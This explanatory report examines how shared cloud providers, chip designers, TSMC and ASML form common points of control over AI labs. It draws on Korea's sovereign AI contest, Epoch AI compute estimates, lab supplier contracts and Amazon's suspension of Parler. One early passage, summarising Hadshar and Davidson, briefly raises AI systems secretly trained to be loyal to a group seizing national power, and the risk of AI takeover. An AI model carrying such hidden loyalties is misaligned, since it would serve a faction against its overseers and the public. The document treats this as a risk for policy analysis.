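# Shared cloud and chip supply as a common point of control over AI labs

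## What a common point of control is and why it matters when many labs are funded

A common point of control in AI development is a supplier or authority that can stop, monitor or slow several labs with a single decision. Labs with different owners, staff and research plans can still share one, because many of them rent their computers from a few companies, which buy their chips from even fewer suppliers. This matters to anyone who funds several labs in the hope that some will carry on if others fail or fall into the wrong hands.

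In August 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams to build national AI models, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. According to Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*, the ministry offered Upstage, NC AI and LG either 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of its older H100s. It offered SK Telecom and Naver Cloud none, because it had picked those two companies to lease out the chips. Asia Business Daily's *Only the Top 2 Will Survive* reported that SK Telecom planned to train its model on its own cluster of more than 1,000 B200s, and Naver Cloud presumably had its own machines too. So one funder was supporting five labs that all depended on two companies' computers, and those two companies were competing with the labs they supplied.

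Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, report that every six months or so the ministry eliminates a team and moves its resources to the survivors. NC AI came last in the first round, and the ministry also disqualified Naver Cloud for using vision and audio components from a Chinese model, under a rule it settled only after the teams had submitted their work. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that the replacement team, Motif Technologies, was eliminated in August 2026 despite strong benchmark results. Kan and colleagues criticize the ministry's judging and describe no interference by either supplier. But the arrangement gave both the funder and the suppliers leverage over several labs, whether or not anyone meant to use it.

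*Compute* is the computing capacity that labs use to train AI models, run them and do research on them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes chips, data centers and electricity in compute, and calls it a frontier lab's main input. An *AI chip* is a processor built for AI calculations. *Training* is the long computation in which a model learns from data, and *inference* is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. A *compute provider* is a company or government center that owns or runs data centers and lets others use them.

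The *funder* is the government body that pays for research and sets its terms. *Performers* carry out the research. The word comes from agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose *For Industry* applies it to defense contractors, corporations and startups. One of DARPA's model agreements sets a fixed payment for each milestone and provides for "continuous involvement" by the government, so even an ordinary research contract gives the funder some influence over the work.

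### Why some people want several projects

Putting all its money and chips into one project could save a government trouble, but Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's best guess is that merging the Western AGI projects would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Their note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), was published by the research organization Forethought, which describes it as rough.

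They see this happening in several ways. A merged project would hold more resources than any of the separate ones, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its malpractice. Nobody would compete with it for customers, so the rest of the world would get worse access to advanced AI. It would also grow closer to the US government, which has only one President and limited attention, and would no longer have to divide that attention among several companies. At the extreme, a small group inside the project might seize permanent control of the country, perhaps with the help of AI systems secretly trained to be loyal to the group.

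Hadshar and Davidson concede several points in favor of a merger. It would end most of the racing between Western projects, which tempts developers to neglect safety. It would also leave fewer security systems for a thief to break and more money to defend them. They discount both points somewhat, since regulation could restrain a race among several companies and a single project might provoke more serious attacks. They cannot tell whether a merger would speed up or slow down the race with China. They would change their minds if they learned, for example, that only a merged project can keep its models from thieves, or that the danger of AI takeover outweighs the danger of concentrated power. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which is lower than the estimates of many who work on the problem. They also think the difference between a well-run and a badly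 run version of either arrangement is larger than the difference between one project and several.

The case for several projects assumes that they can act separately. A lab that exposes a rival's misconduct must be able to survive the consequences, and a lab that offers to serve customers whom others have turned away needs the chips to do so. If one company or ministry can withdraw everyone's compute, neither lab is much of a check on that company or ministry, or on whoever influences it. Hadshar and Davidson distrust the checks and balances that might be built into a single project because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. The same objection applies to labs that remain separate only because their common supplier permits it.

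Five labs that depend on the same cloud and chip supply still have advantages over a single lab. They have five sets of researchers with different ideas, more people who might spot a hidden loyalty, and, in ordinary times, real competition for customers. But they aren't protected if someone uses the shared supply to control them all, and that protection is a large part of the reason for funding five labs.

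Suppose, for illustration, that each of five labs has a 10 percent chance of being out of action at some critical moment, and that the causes are unrelated. The chance that all five are out together is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that all five depend on one supplier, which has a 2 percent chance of failing or refusing service at that moment. The chance of losing all five rises to slightly more than 2 percent, about 2,000 times higher, although the labs themselves are no less reliable. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several units that were expected to fail independently.

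### Legal and operational independence

A lab can be independent in two senses. It has *legal independence* when it has its own owners, board and contracts, so that no other organization has the right to run it. It has *operational independence* from a supplier or funder when it can keep working after that supplier or funder objects. Company records and contracts largely settle whether a lab is legally independent. Operational independence has to be judged against a particular supplier or funder, and it is a matter of degree, since a lab might keep working for a week or a year, at full scale or at a tenth of it.

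Upstage, for instance, is legally separate from the ministry, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud. But its rivals leased out the chips it received for the national project, and the ministry paid the rent. Asia Business Daily reported a budget of 31 billion won for 1,000 chips for one team over half a year. SK Telecom had its own cluster, so it could have kept training if the ministry had dropped it from the contest. It would have been more vulnerable to an objection from Nvidia, which made the cluster's chips, at least when it needed to buy more.

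A funder can also create uncertainty for every lab it funds without interfering with their hardware. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry plans a separate program for frontier models, worth 4.7 trillion won and due to start in March 2027. The ministry expects to choose the two winners of the existing contest in February, but the new plan has raised doubts about whether they will receive the support it first promised. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage have no authority over one another, but all three are waiting on the same decision.

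### Why compute is easier to control than ideas or staff

Labs also depend on data, algorithms and skilled people, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute has four properties that make it well suited to governing AI. They rate it against the other inputs and the trained model, using their own judgment rather than measurements.

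| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large amounts of compute are *detectable* because they take up space and power. According to Sastry and colleagues' figures, a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking and cooling. Compute is also *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, most crudely by unplugging the network or the power. By contrast, anyone can easily copy an algorithm once a researcher publishes it, and the US government failed in the 1970s to restrict even the RSA encryption method. Compute is *quantifiable* because an inspector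 can count chips and look up their speed and memory, whereas nobody has a good unit for the talent of a research team. Finally, its *supply chain is concentrated*. A very few companies dominate several of its steps, and newcomers need years and billions of dollars to join them.

Suppliers' control over AI labs gets stronger as the labs need more compute. The compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months between 2010 and 2023, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more. Labs made up most of the difference by using more chips. A lab that wants to stay at the frontier therefore has to keep getting more chips from its suppliers, and the ones it already has offer only limited protection if a supplier refuses.

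This control has limits. Detecting a data center does not reveal what is running inside it, and finding out generally requires the owner's cooperation. A single copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen chips, so a supplier has much more control over training, and over service to millions of users, than over a model that has already leaked. Sastry and colleagues add that better algorithms could weaken this control over time, and they include the concentration of power among the risks of using it.

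### Denial, surveillance and priority

In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) give the best-known account of what control over such a supplier allows. They describe the world economy as a set of networks in which a few *hubs* have far more connections than anyone else. Businesses build hubs because central systems are cheaper and more useful, but a state with authority over a hub can also deny others the use of it, which they call the *chokepoint effect*, or watch what passes through it. They call this second use the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design in which a few observers can see everyone.

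One example of a common point of control is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. In the 1970s, the New York bank that later became Citibank was promoting its own messaging system, and other banks worried about depending on a competitor. They set up SWIFT as a cooperative to avoid this, but they ended up with a much larger dependence. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions used SWIFT, and the United States and its allies could both gather information from it and cut countries off.

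Farrell and Newman argue that to use a hub, a state needs both legal or physical jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions capable of using it. They found that, on the internet, the United States could compel companies to hand over information but had no domestic institutions for demanding that they cut off other states. A government may therefore be able to monitor customers through a supplier well before it can cut them off, or the reverse.

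The theory fits compute imperfectly. Banks join SWIFT because other banks use it, but a lab gains little from renting compute from the same provider as its rivals. Compute is concentrated in a few suppliers mainly because data centers and chip factories are expensive and capacity is scarce. Farrell and Newman exempt commodities that have many suppliers and need no network, so new suppliers could in principle weaken control over AI labs more easily than a new messaging system could displace SWIFT. But while there are few suppliers, a lab that loses access to compute is in much the same trouble as a bank that loses access to SWIFT.

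Scarcity gives chip and cloud suppliers a form of control that payment messaging hardly allows, because a chip busy with one lab's work is unavailable to everyone else, while one bank's message does not use up another's. When supply is short, somebody has to decide the order in which customers receive chips or capacity, which is called *allocation priority*. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders. Whoever sets the priority can slow a lab without refusing it anything or, perhaps, breaking any contract, and the lab may find it hard to tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary shortage.

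Another program of the same Korean ministry combines all three forms of control. Digital Today reports that the ministry is lending about 3,000 government-owned chips to 52 projects, chosen from 121 proposals. It plans to check usage every month, and to take back and reassign chips if a project falls short of its plan or uses them for something else. These rules are sensible for public property, but they also let one office decide who gets chips, see how much each project uses them, and take them away.

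### Suppliers acting for themselves and governments acting through them

A supplier may use its control over a lab for its own reasons. It may fear for its reputation, want the capacity for itself, or compete with the lab, as SK Telecom competed with Upstage. In that case, its power extends only to its own machines and contracts, and a lab that falls out with it can try to rent elsewhere.

A government can instead act through the supplier, by order or by pressure. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) studies compute providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, and some people favor this approach because it would offer a way to halt dangerous work. When a government acts this way, a second supplier helps only if the same government cannot command it too. Two cloud companies in one country may become a single point of control when the state gives both the same order, even if they otherwise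 make decisions separately.

The Korean ministry had a weaker kind of control over the five teams because it acted as a paying customer. If it had stopped paying for Upstage's chips, Upstage could in principle have found private money and kept using the same machines. A legal order requiring the machines' owner to cut Upstage off would have ended its access regardless of who was paying.

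## Who supplies the leading AI labs with chips and computing capacity

The Korean teams depended on two companies' computers, and those companies depended on Nvidia's chips. The largest American labs have more suppliers and roughly a thousand times as much compute as a team with 1,024 H100s. But they still share suppliers at several stages of the supply chain, especially those close to chip manufacturing.

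OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rent nearly all their chips and computing capacity. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which SpaceX bought) belong to companies that have their own data centers.

### How much compute the five labs use

The research organization Epoch AI tracks the resources that go into AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute each lab had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

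| Lab | Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI calculates *H100-equivalents* by dividing a chip's rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip with twice the H100's rating counts as two. The ratings don't account for memory or software, and Epoch AI warns that chips with equal ratings can perform differently. The intervals for OpenAI's and DeepMind's compute overlap so much that either lab may have had the most. Anthropic almost certainly had much less than OpenAI.

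Few labs publish chip counts, so Epoch AI estimates them from other figures, as its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains. (The documentation also gives a slightly higher median for SpaceXAI, 635,000.) OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had about 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch divides that power among chips, assuming that OpenAI's mix resembled what Nvidia had been selling. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so a megawatt runs nearly 690 of them. The newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt gives about 1,210 H100-equivalents. The estimate therefore depends on how many of the newer chips were already running, so Epoch allows for a delay of six weeks to six months between a chip's sale and its use. As a check, Epoch also divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent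 on cloud compute in 2025 by rental prices. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the estimate based on power.

The Anthropic estimate starts from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, so Epoch widens the interval to allow for bias. The memo gives Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have grown late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. Amazon's data centers provide some independent evidence. Epoch estimates that one campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic and that another in Mississippi probably added 200,000. Anthropic also rented other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total above one million is believable.

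The computing capacity of Google's and Meta's labs is the hardest to estimate because their parent companies also use AI chips for many other things. Epoch can use chip sales to estimate how much each company owns, but neither discloses its lab's share. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Its chief financial officer said that around half of this kind of compute served Google Cloud. Part of that half also runs DeepMind's models, which business customers use through the cloud, so Epoch has to guess the lab's portion of each half. It estimates DeepMind's share at 46 percent of the total, with a range from about a third to two-thirds. Meta also uses its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its users. Epoch estimates that Meta's lab uses between 33 and 80 percent of the company's chips, a range it calls "pretty rough".

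The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five labs probably used less than half of the operating total. There is plenty of compute elsewhere for a lab that loses its supplier, but other customers are using it, and the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 percent in 2026 when Epoch wrote in May.

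### Who rents from whom

The table below shows the leading labs' suppliers in late 2026. It draws on Epoch's work and on reports of Anthropic's filings with US regulators before its planned stock market listing. A *neocloud*, such as CoreWeave, Nebius or Fluidstack, is a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips or the data centers for them. TPUs are Google's own AI chips, and Trainium is Amazon's.

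| Lab | Parent with data centers | Outside providers | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave; also Amazon and Google | Nvidia, with orders for AMD, Broadcom and Amazon chips |
| Anthropic | None | Mainly Amazon and Google; also Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave and Fluidstack | Trainium, TPU, Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | Google | SpaceX, which rents chips to Google | TPU, Nvidia |
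| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius | Nvidia, AMD |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | Probably Oracle | Nvidia |

Google supplies four of the five labs, because it owns DeepMind and rents to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. CoreWeave supplies three, and so does Oracle if SpaceXAI still uses the cluster it rented from Oracle in 2024. These counts don't show how much compute each supplier provides. Amazon's two campuses alone may have provided 42 to 59 percent of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. Meta's lab probably got less than a tenth of its compute from outside providers at that time, because most of its contracts with them had barely begun.

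In 2025 OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. Each has since signed with some of the other's suppliers. OpenAI made a deal with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026, and Anthropic added CoreWeave in April. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also names the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda among Anthropic's suppliers. Each lab now depends less on any one company, but the two share four providers, so they are more exposed to the same providers' decisions.

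Two cloud contracts may also rely on the same data centers. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, Microsoft gets some of its compute from neoclouds and rents it out again. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. A lab that rents from both Microsoft and CoreWeave may therefore think it has two suppliers when part of its Microsoft capacity is in CoreWeave's data centers.

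These companies supply one another even though they compete. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and part of Colossus 2. It pays $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month starting in October, and the startup Reflection AI made a smaller deal. Colossus 1 and Google's chips together come to about 560,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX had about 1.4 million in mid-2026 and was adding more.

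Anthropic competes with the labs inside Google and SpaceX while running its models on both companies' machines. Either company could help its own lab by refusing to supply Anthropic, though it would lose a very large customer. Google also rents computing capacity, even though it probably owns more AI compute than anyone else. An industry analyst cited by Epoch claims that Google could not get enough of its own TPUs and had to buy large numbers of Nvidia chips. That shortage may also explain why it rents.

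Labs with a rich parent company are less vulnerable to outside suppliers, but they have no operational independence from the parent. Google can move chips from DeepMind to its cloud customers, including Anthropic, or from those customers to DeepMind. DeepMind's researchers have no contract for computing capacity to enforce against Google, and they would lose access to its data centers if they left over a disagreement.

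Cloud companies also run some models themselves. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, which it runs on its own chips. Epoch's figure for OpenAI's compute probably leaves out these chips, and including them might raise the figure by up to a quarter. OpenAI can't reassign the chips to research, and it has received no share of the revenue from them since a renegotiation in April 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the compute that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve Claude, and Epoch counts that compute as Anthropic's.

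### Capacity in use and capacity on paper

Announced deals can make labs' computing capacity look much larger than it is. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 26 gigawatts of contracts for OpenAI: 10 with Nvidia, 10 with Broadcom and 6 with AMD. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts. The index counts 6 gigawatts for Anthropic, an undercount because companies have stated only some of its Amazon and Google deals in gigawatts.

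Air Street Press also sorts Nvidia's recent Grace-Blackwell chips by how far each project has progressed. On July 1, 2026, it counted 100,128 chips in operation, 308,640 being installed and 1.66 million that had been announced, so less than 5 percent of the total were running. South Korea's national program promises 260,000 Blackwell chips of various kinds, but the index lists 4,000 in operation at Naver Cloud and around 1,000 at SK Telecom.

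Anthropic's spending plans are just as far from its present capacity, and the figures rose from one filing to the next during the autumn. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the October filing, which included plans for the company's own data centers. By November 10, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Of this, $70.7 billion (about 8 percent) falls due in the twelve months from the end of September.

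Some of the capacity may never arrive. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, finds $213.8 billion of commitments that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or carry termination rights. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* similarly distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity with power and permits. A contract for 2028 does not help a lab that loses its provider in 2026. If anything, it gives suppliers another form of influence, because a lab planning around future chips has reason to avoid offending the company that will deliver them.

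An AI lab that moves away from the big clouds may still rely on just as many companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such project, in which Anthropic is leasing more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for five years. AI XPV Platform, a company created for the deal, buys and owns the racks. Fluidstack rents five data centers to house them and supplies the space to Anthropic. The developers TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 are each building one of the sites, and Fluidstack has a part in the ventures building the other two. Google and Broadcom, which both profit from TPU sales, guarantee some of the payments. Having several site owners protects Anthropic if one developer fails, but all five sites depend on Fluidstack and all the chips are Google designs.

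### Who owns the world's AI compute

The largest data-center owners are called *hyperscalers*. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024.

An earlier Epoch AI post put the same five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent. A counting error probably explains the difference. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that until April 15, Oracle's Nvidia chips were counted twice, the second time under "Other" owners, which inflated the world total by about 5 percent. Dividing the newer figures of 71 and 63 percent by 1.05 gives 68 and 60 percent, very close to the older ones. The dates don't fit perfectly, though, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) is dated April 6, before the correction, and already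 gives "over 70%".

The 71 percent includes chips that the hyperscalers use themselves, so it overstates how much they could withdraw from outside labs. Meta, with a little over 10 percent of the world total, had no cloud business. The other four companies rent out compute and together owned about 60 percent. Google had about a quarter of the world total, mostly in TPUs, and used much of that for its own products.

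Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers, not counting smuggled chips or the compute they rent abroad. So a lab that fell out with all the American providers could not expect to find much capacity in China, even if both governments allowed it to look there.

### Chip designers

Nvidia dominates the supply of AI chips. Epoch estimates that by the end of 2025 it had sold computing power equivalent to more than 13 million of its H100 chips, about two-thirds of all the AI computing power sold by then. Google's TPUs made up nearly a fifth, equivalent to 3.7 million H100s. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, but each is equivalent to about two-thirds of an H100, so their share was under 5 percent. Most of the remainder came from AMD and the Chinese company Huawei.

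Broadcom helps Google turn its TPU designs into finished chips, and also has the order for OpenAI's 10 gigawatts of custom chips. OpenAI's plan to rely less on Nvidia therefore means it will share a supplier with Google and Anthropic.

Nvidia sells most of its chips to the companies that already own most of the compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines Nvidia's statements with analysts' estimates and attributes about 21 percent of Nvidia's 2025 data-center revenue to Microsoft, 13 percent to Meta, about 9 percent each to Amazon and Google, and 7 or 8 percent to Oracle. The five companies' combined share had fallen to slightly over half by the quarter that ended in January 2026. Nvidia also depends on these buyers. According to The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers*, some of its largest buyers may cut back, which gives Nvidia good reason to invest in neoclouds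 and AI companies.

OpenAI gets most of its access to Nvidia chips through cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Nvidia's annual report mentions "one AI research and deployment company" that accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers, and Epoch thinks this is very likely OpenAI. To deny OpenAI chips, Nvidia would have to persuade these cloud companies to help, or sell them fewer chips and hope that they passed the shortage on to OpenAI.

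### Factories, memory and lithography

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but do not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC, made the processors for Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium2 and AMD's Instinct series. Epoch's figures for Nvidia, Google and Amazon add up to nearly 90 percent of the AI computing power sold through 2025, and AMD's chips raise TSMC's share further. Huawei is the main exception, since it relies largely on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

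To work as an AI chip, a newly made processor needs *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Three companies make nearly all of this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC also does most of the *advanced packaging*, the step that joins processor and memory on a shared base with very fine wiring.

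Venkat Somala found, in a March 2026 Epoch AI *Data Insight*, that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processors themselves, held up AI chip production in 2025. This weakens the protection a lab gets from using several kinds of chip. When packaging is scarce, a new design from Google or Amazon takes up capacity that could have gone to Nvidia's chips, so the world's total supply may hardly change.

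The last company in the chain is ASML, in the Netherlands. It is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC needs them to make processors, and all three memory makers use them too. The processor and memory in an AI chip come from different companies, often in different countries, but both depend on ASML's machines.

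In late 2025, a typical OpenAI job ran on Nvidia chips in a Microsoft or Oracle data center, while much of Anthropic's work ran on Trainium2 chips at Amazon's Indiana campus. TSMC made both sets of processors using ASML's lithography machines, although the two labs had different cloud providers, chip designers and software. A map of suppliers that stopped at the cloud companies would have made the labs look almost completely separate.

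### How quickly each layer could stop a lab

Depending on the same chipmaker, TSMC, is less immediately dangerous for labs than depending on the same cloud provider. A cloud provider can close a lab's accounts or switch off its machines, stopping work within hours or days. A data center's owner or electricity supplier can do the same at a single site. At the end of 2025, losing the Indiana campus alone would have cut Anthropic's compute by about 40 percent.

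A chip designer or factory can't easily do this, because chips already in a data center keep working when new ones stop coming. Computing capacity would even keep growing for a while. If 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and only 12 to 16 million were running, another 4 to 8 million had yet to enter service.

Within a year or two, however, the shortage would do serious damage. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. If it had received no more, it would have finished 2025 with roughly a seventeenth of the compute it actually had, and would no longer have been at the frontier. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If growth is steady at that rate, about 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold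 is less than a year old. Luke Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total capacity has grown faster, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that continued, a lab that kept its present chips but added none would have 30 percent of its former share of world compute after one year and 9 percent after two.

Losing the supply of new chips would hurt a lab more if its rivals kept theirs. If an earthquake or a war closed TSMC's factories, all five labs would stop growing at about the same time, so none would fall behind the others for that reason, and each could go on training and serving models at its current size. If a supplier refused only one lab, that lab would fall further behind every month. TSMC would find this hard to do, because it sells to Nvidia and Broadcom and may not know which lab will eventually use a given processor. Google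 is better placed than anyone else to cut off a lab's current computing capacity as well as its future supply. It could close Anthropic's cloud accounts this week and send next year's TPUs to someone else.

A cutoff by ASML would take the longest to affect a lab. If ASML stopped selling new machines, TSMC and the memory makers could keep using the ones they had, and the effect would appear over several years as new factories failed to open. Withdrawing spare parts and engineers would hurt existing factories sooner, because the machines need constant maintenance, but a lab's own data centers would still be running when the first production lines stopped.

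## How a supplier can cut off a lab's computing capacity

Google could technically close Anthropic's cloud accounts within a week, but their contract may not allow it. No cloud company is publicly known to have cut off a leading AI lab's compute in 2025 or 2026, though quieter refusals, such as declining to renew a contract, could easily have gone unnoticed. The evidence on how a cutoff would happen therefore comes from contracts, Amazon's removal of the social network Parler in 2021, and SpaceX's lease of a data center to Anthropic. SpaceX's chief executive has talked about taking that data center back.

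### From the decision to the loss of access

A cutoff starts with someone who has the authority to order it. At a large cloud company that might be an executive, advised by lawyers and by the staff who handle abuse of the service. At SpaceX it would probably be Elon Musk, the founder and chief executive, because nobody else at the company could easily overrule him about a customer. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a version of the prospectus for its stock market listing, puts Musk's share of the votes after the listing at about 82.4 percent, enough to choose and remove a majority of the directors.

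The supplier then needs a contract clause that permits the cutoff. Amazon's standard customer agreement from around 2024 let Amazon suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it determined that the customer posed a security risk, exposed Amazon to liability or had broken the agreement. Amazon could also end the agreement "for any reason" with at least 30 days' notice. Google Cloud's standard terms from the same period let Google terminate "for its convenience" with 30 days' notice. If a customer broke the acceptable use rules, Google would ask it to correct the problem and could suspend the service after 24 hours, or sooner in an emergency.

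These terms matter most to small labs that sign up online. A lab that spends billions negotiates its own contract, which can lengthen the notice period or remove the supplier's right to terminate at will. Outsiders seldom see these contracts. Even a favorable one usually lets the supplier act immediately in some cases, such as unpaid bills, a security emergency or a legal order.

To end the lab's access, the provider disables its accounts and passwords, then stops its machines or blocks their network connections. If the lab rents a whole data center, the owner may also control the doors and the power. Any running job stops. Training programs regularly save a *checkpoint*, a file with the state of the unfinished model, so that they can restart after a hardware failure. If a job on 100,000 chips last saved an hour ago, the lab loses at most 100,000 chip-hours of work. *SpaceX*, from the newsletter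 robonomics, estimates that Anthropic's original lease cost about $5 per chip-hour. At that rate, the lost hour would be worth about $500,000, a small sum for a frontier lab.

Losing the checkpoint would be far worse. If the only copy is in the supplier's storage, the lab can't restart the job anywhere else. Nor can it run a finished model elsewhere if the supplier holds the only copy of the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Under the SpaceX agreements Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data, but ownership doesn't let a lab run a model whose files it can't reach. Amazon's standard agreement normally gave customers who had paid their bills 30 days after termination to retrieve their data, but it didn't guarantee this in some cases where Amazon terminated for cause. A careful lab keeps a recent copy of its weights somewhere the supplier can't reach.

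A supplier can also hurt a lab without closing any account, by letting a contract run out or declining to sell the lab more capacity.

| Form of cutoff | Warning | Effect on the lab | What restrains the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate suspension | Hours, or none | Work stops, and the lab may lose access to stored files | The need for a ground in the contract, and damages if the ground is false |
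| Termination after notice | Often 30 to 90 days | The lab can copy its data and look for replacements before the machines stop | Any initial period during which neither side may cancel |
| Non-renewal | Months or years, since the contract gives the end date | The lab loses the same capacity, on a date it could plan for | Very little, unless the lab has an option to renew |
| Refusal to expand | None needed | Current work continues, but the lab falls behind growing rivals | Very little, unless the supplier has promised future capacity |

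A lab would find it hard to challenge a supplier in court for refusing to renew its contract or expand its capacity, because the supplier breaks no promise and can always cite a shortage. These refusals harm a lab more slowly than termination does. But the world's compute is growing so fast that a lab refused more capacity could fall behind the frontier within a year or two, almost as surely as if its contract had been terminated.

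### Amazon's suspension of Parler

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, ran on Amazon's cloud. On January 9, 2021, three days after a mob attacked the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler it would suspend its account the following night. Amazon had reported 98 posts to Parler that it considered encouragement to violence, and had concluded that Parler could not keep such posts off its service. Amazon promised to preserve Parler's data so the company could move it. Parler went offline little more than a day after the notice.

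Parler sued on January 11, arguing among other things that Amazon owed it 30 days to fix any breach. On January 21 Barbara Rothstein, a federal judge in Seattle, refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She found that the agreement let Amazon suspend or terminate the account at once over a breach like this one, and that Parler hadn't denied being in breach. She also rejected the idea that the public interest favored making Amazon host violent posts. Parler stayed offline until mid-February, when it came back with a smaller hosting company.

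The court ruled quickly by legal standards, but Parler would have been offline for ten days even if it had won. Parler needed only ordinary web servers, which many companies rent out, yet it took five weeks to return, partly because other suppliers also refused to deal with it. An AI lab would need much scarcer machines.

A lab that pays billions and has broken no rules would have a better contract and a stronger legal case than Parler did. Parler's fees were trivial to Amazon, and it had a weak answer to the charge that it had broken the rules. Even if the lab won, it might recover much less than it lost, because standard cloud terms usually exclude lost profits and cap damages at about a year's fees.

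### Losing inference and losing training

A lab that can't run its finished models stops earning almost immediately. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80 percent of it from businesses that pay by usage. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. If Claude went down everywhere, the usage fees would stop the same day. Many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice, so some would move to a rival and might not return.

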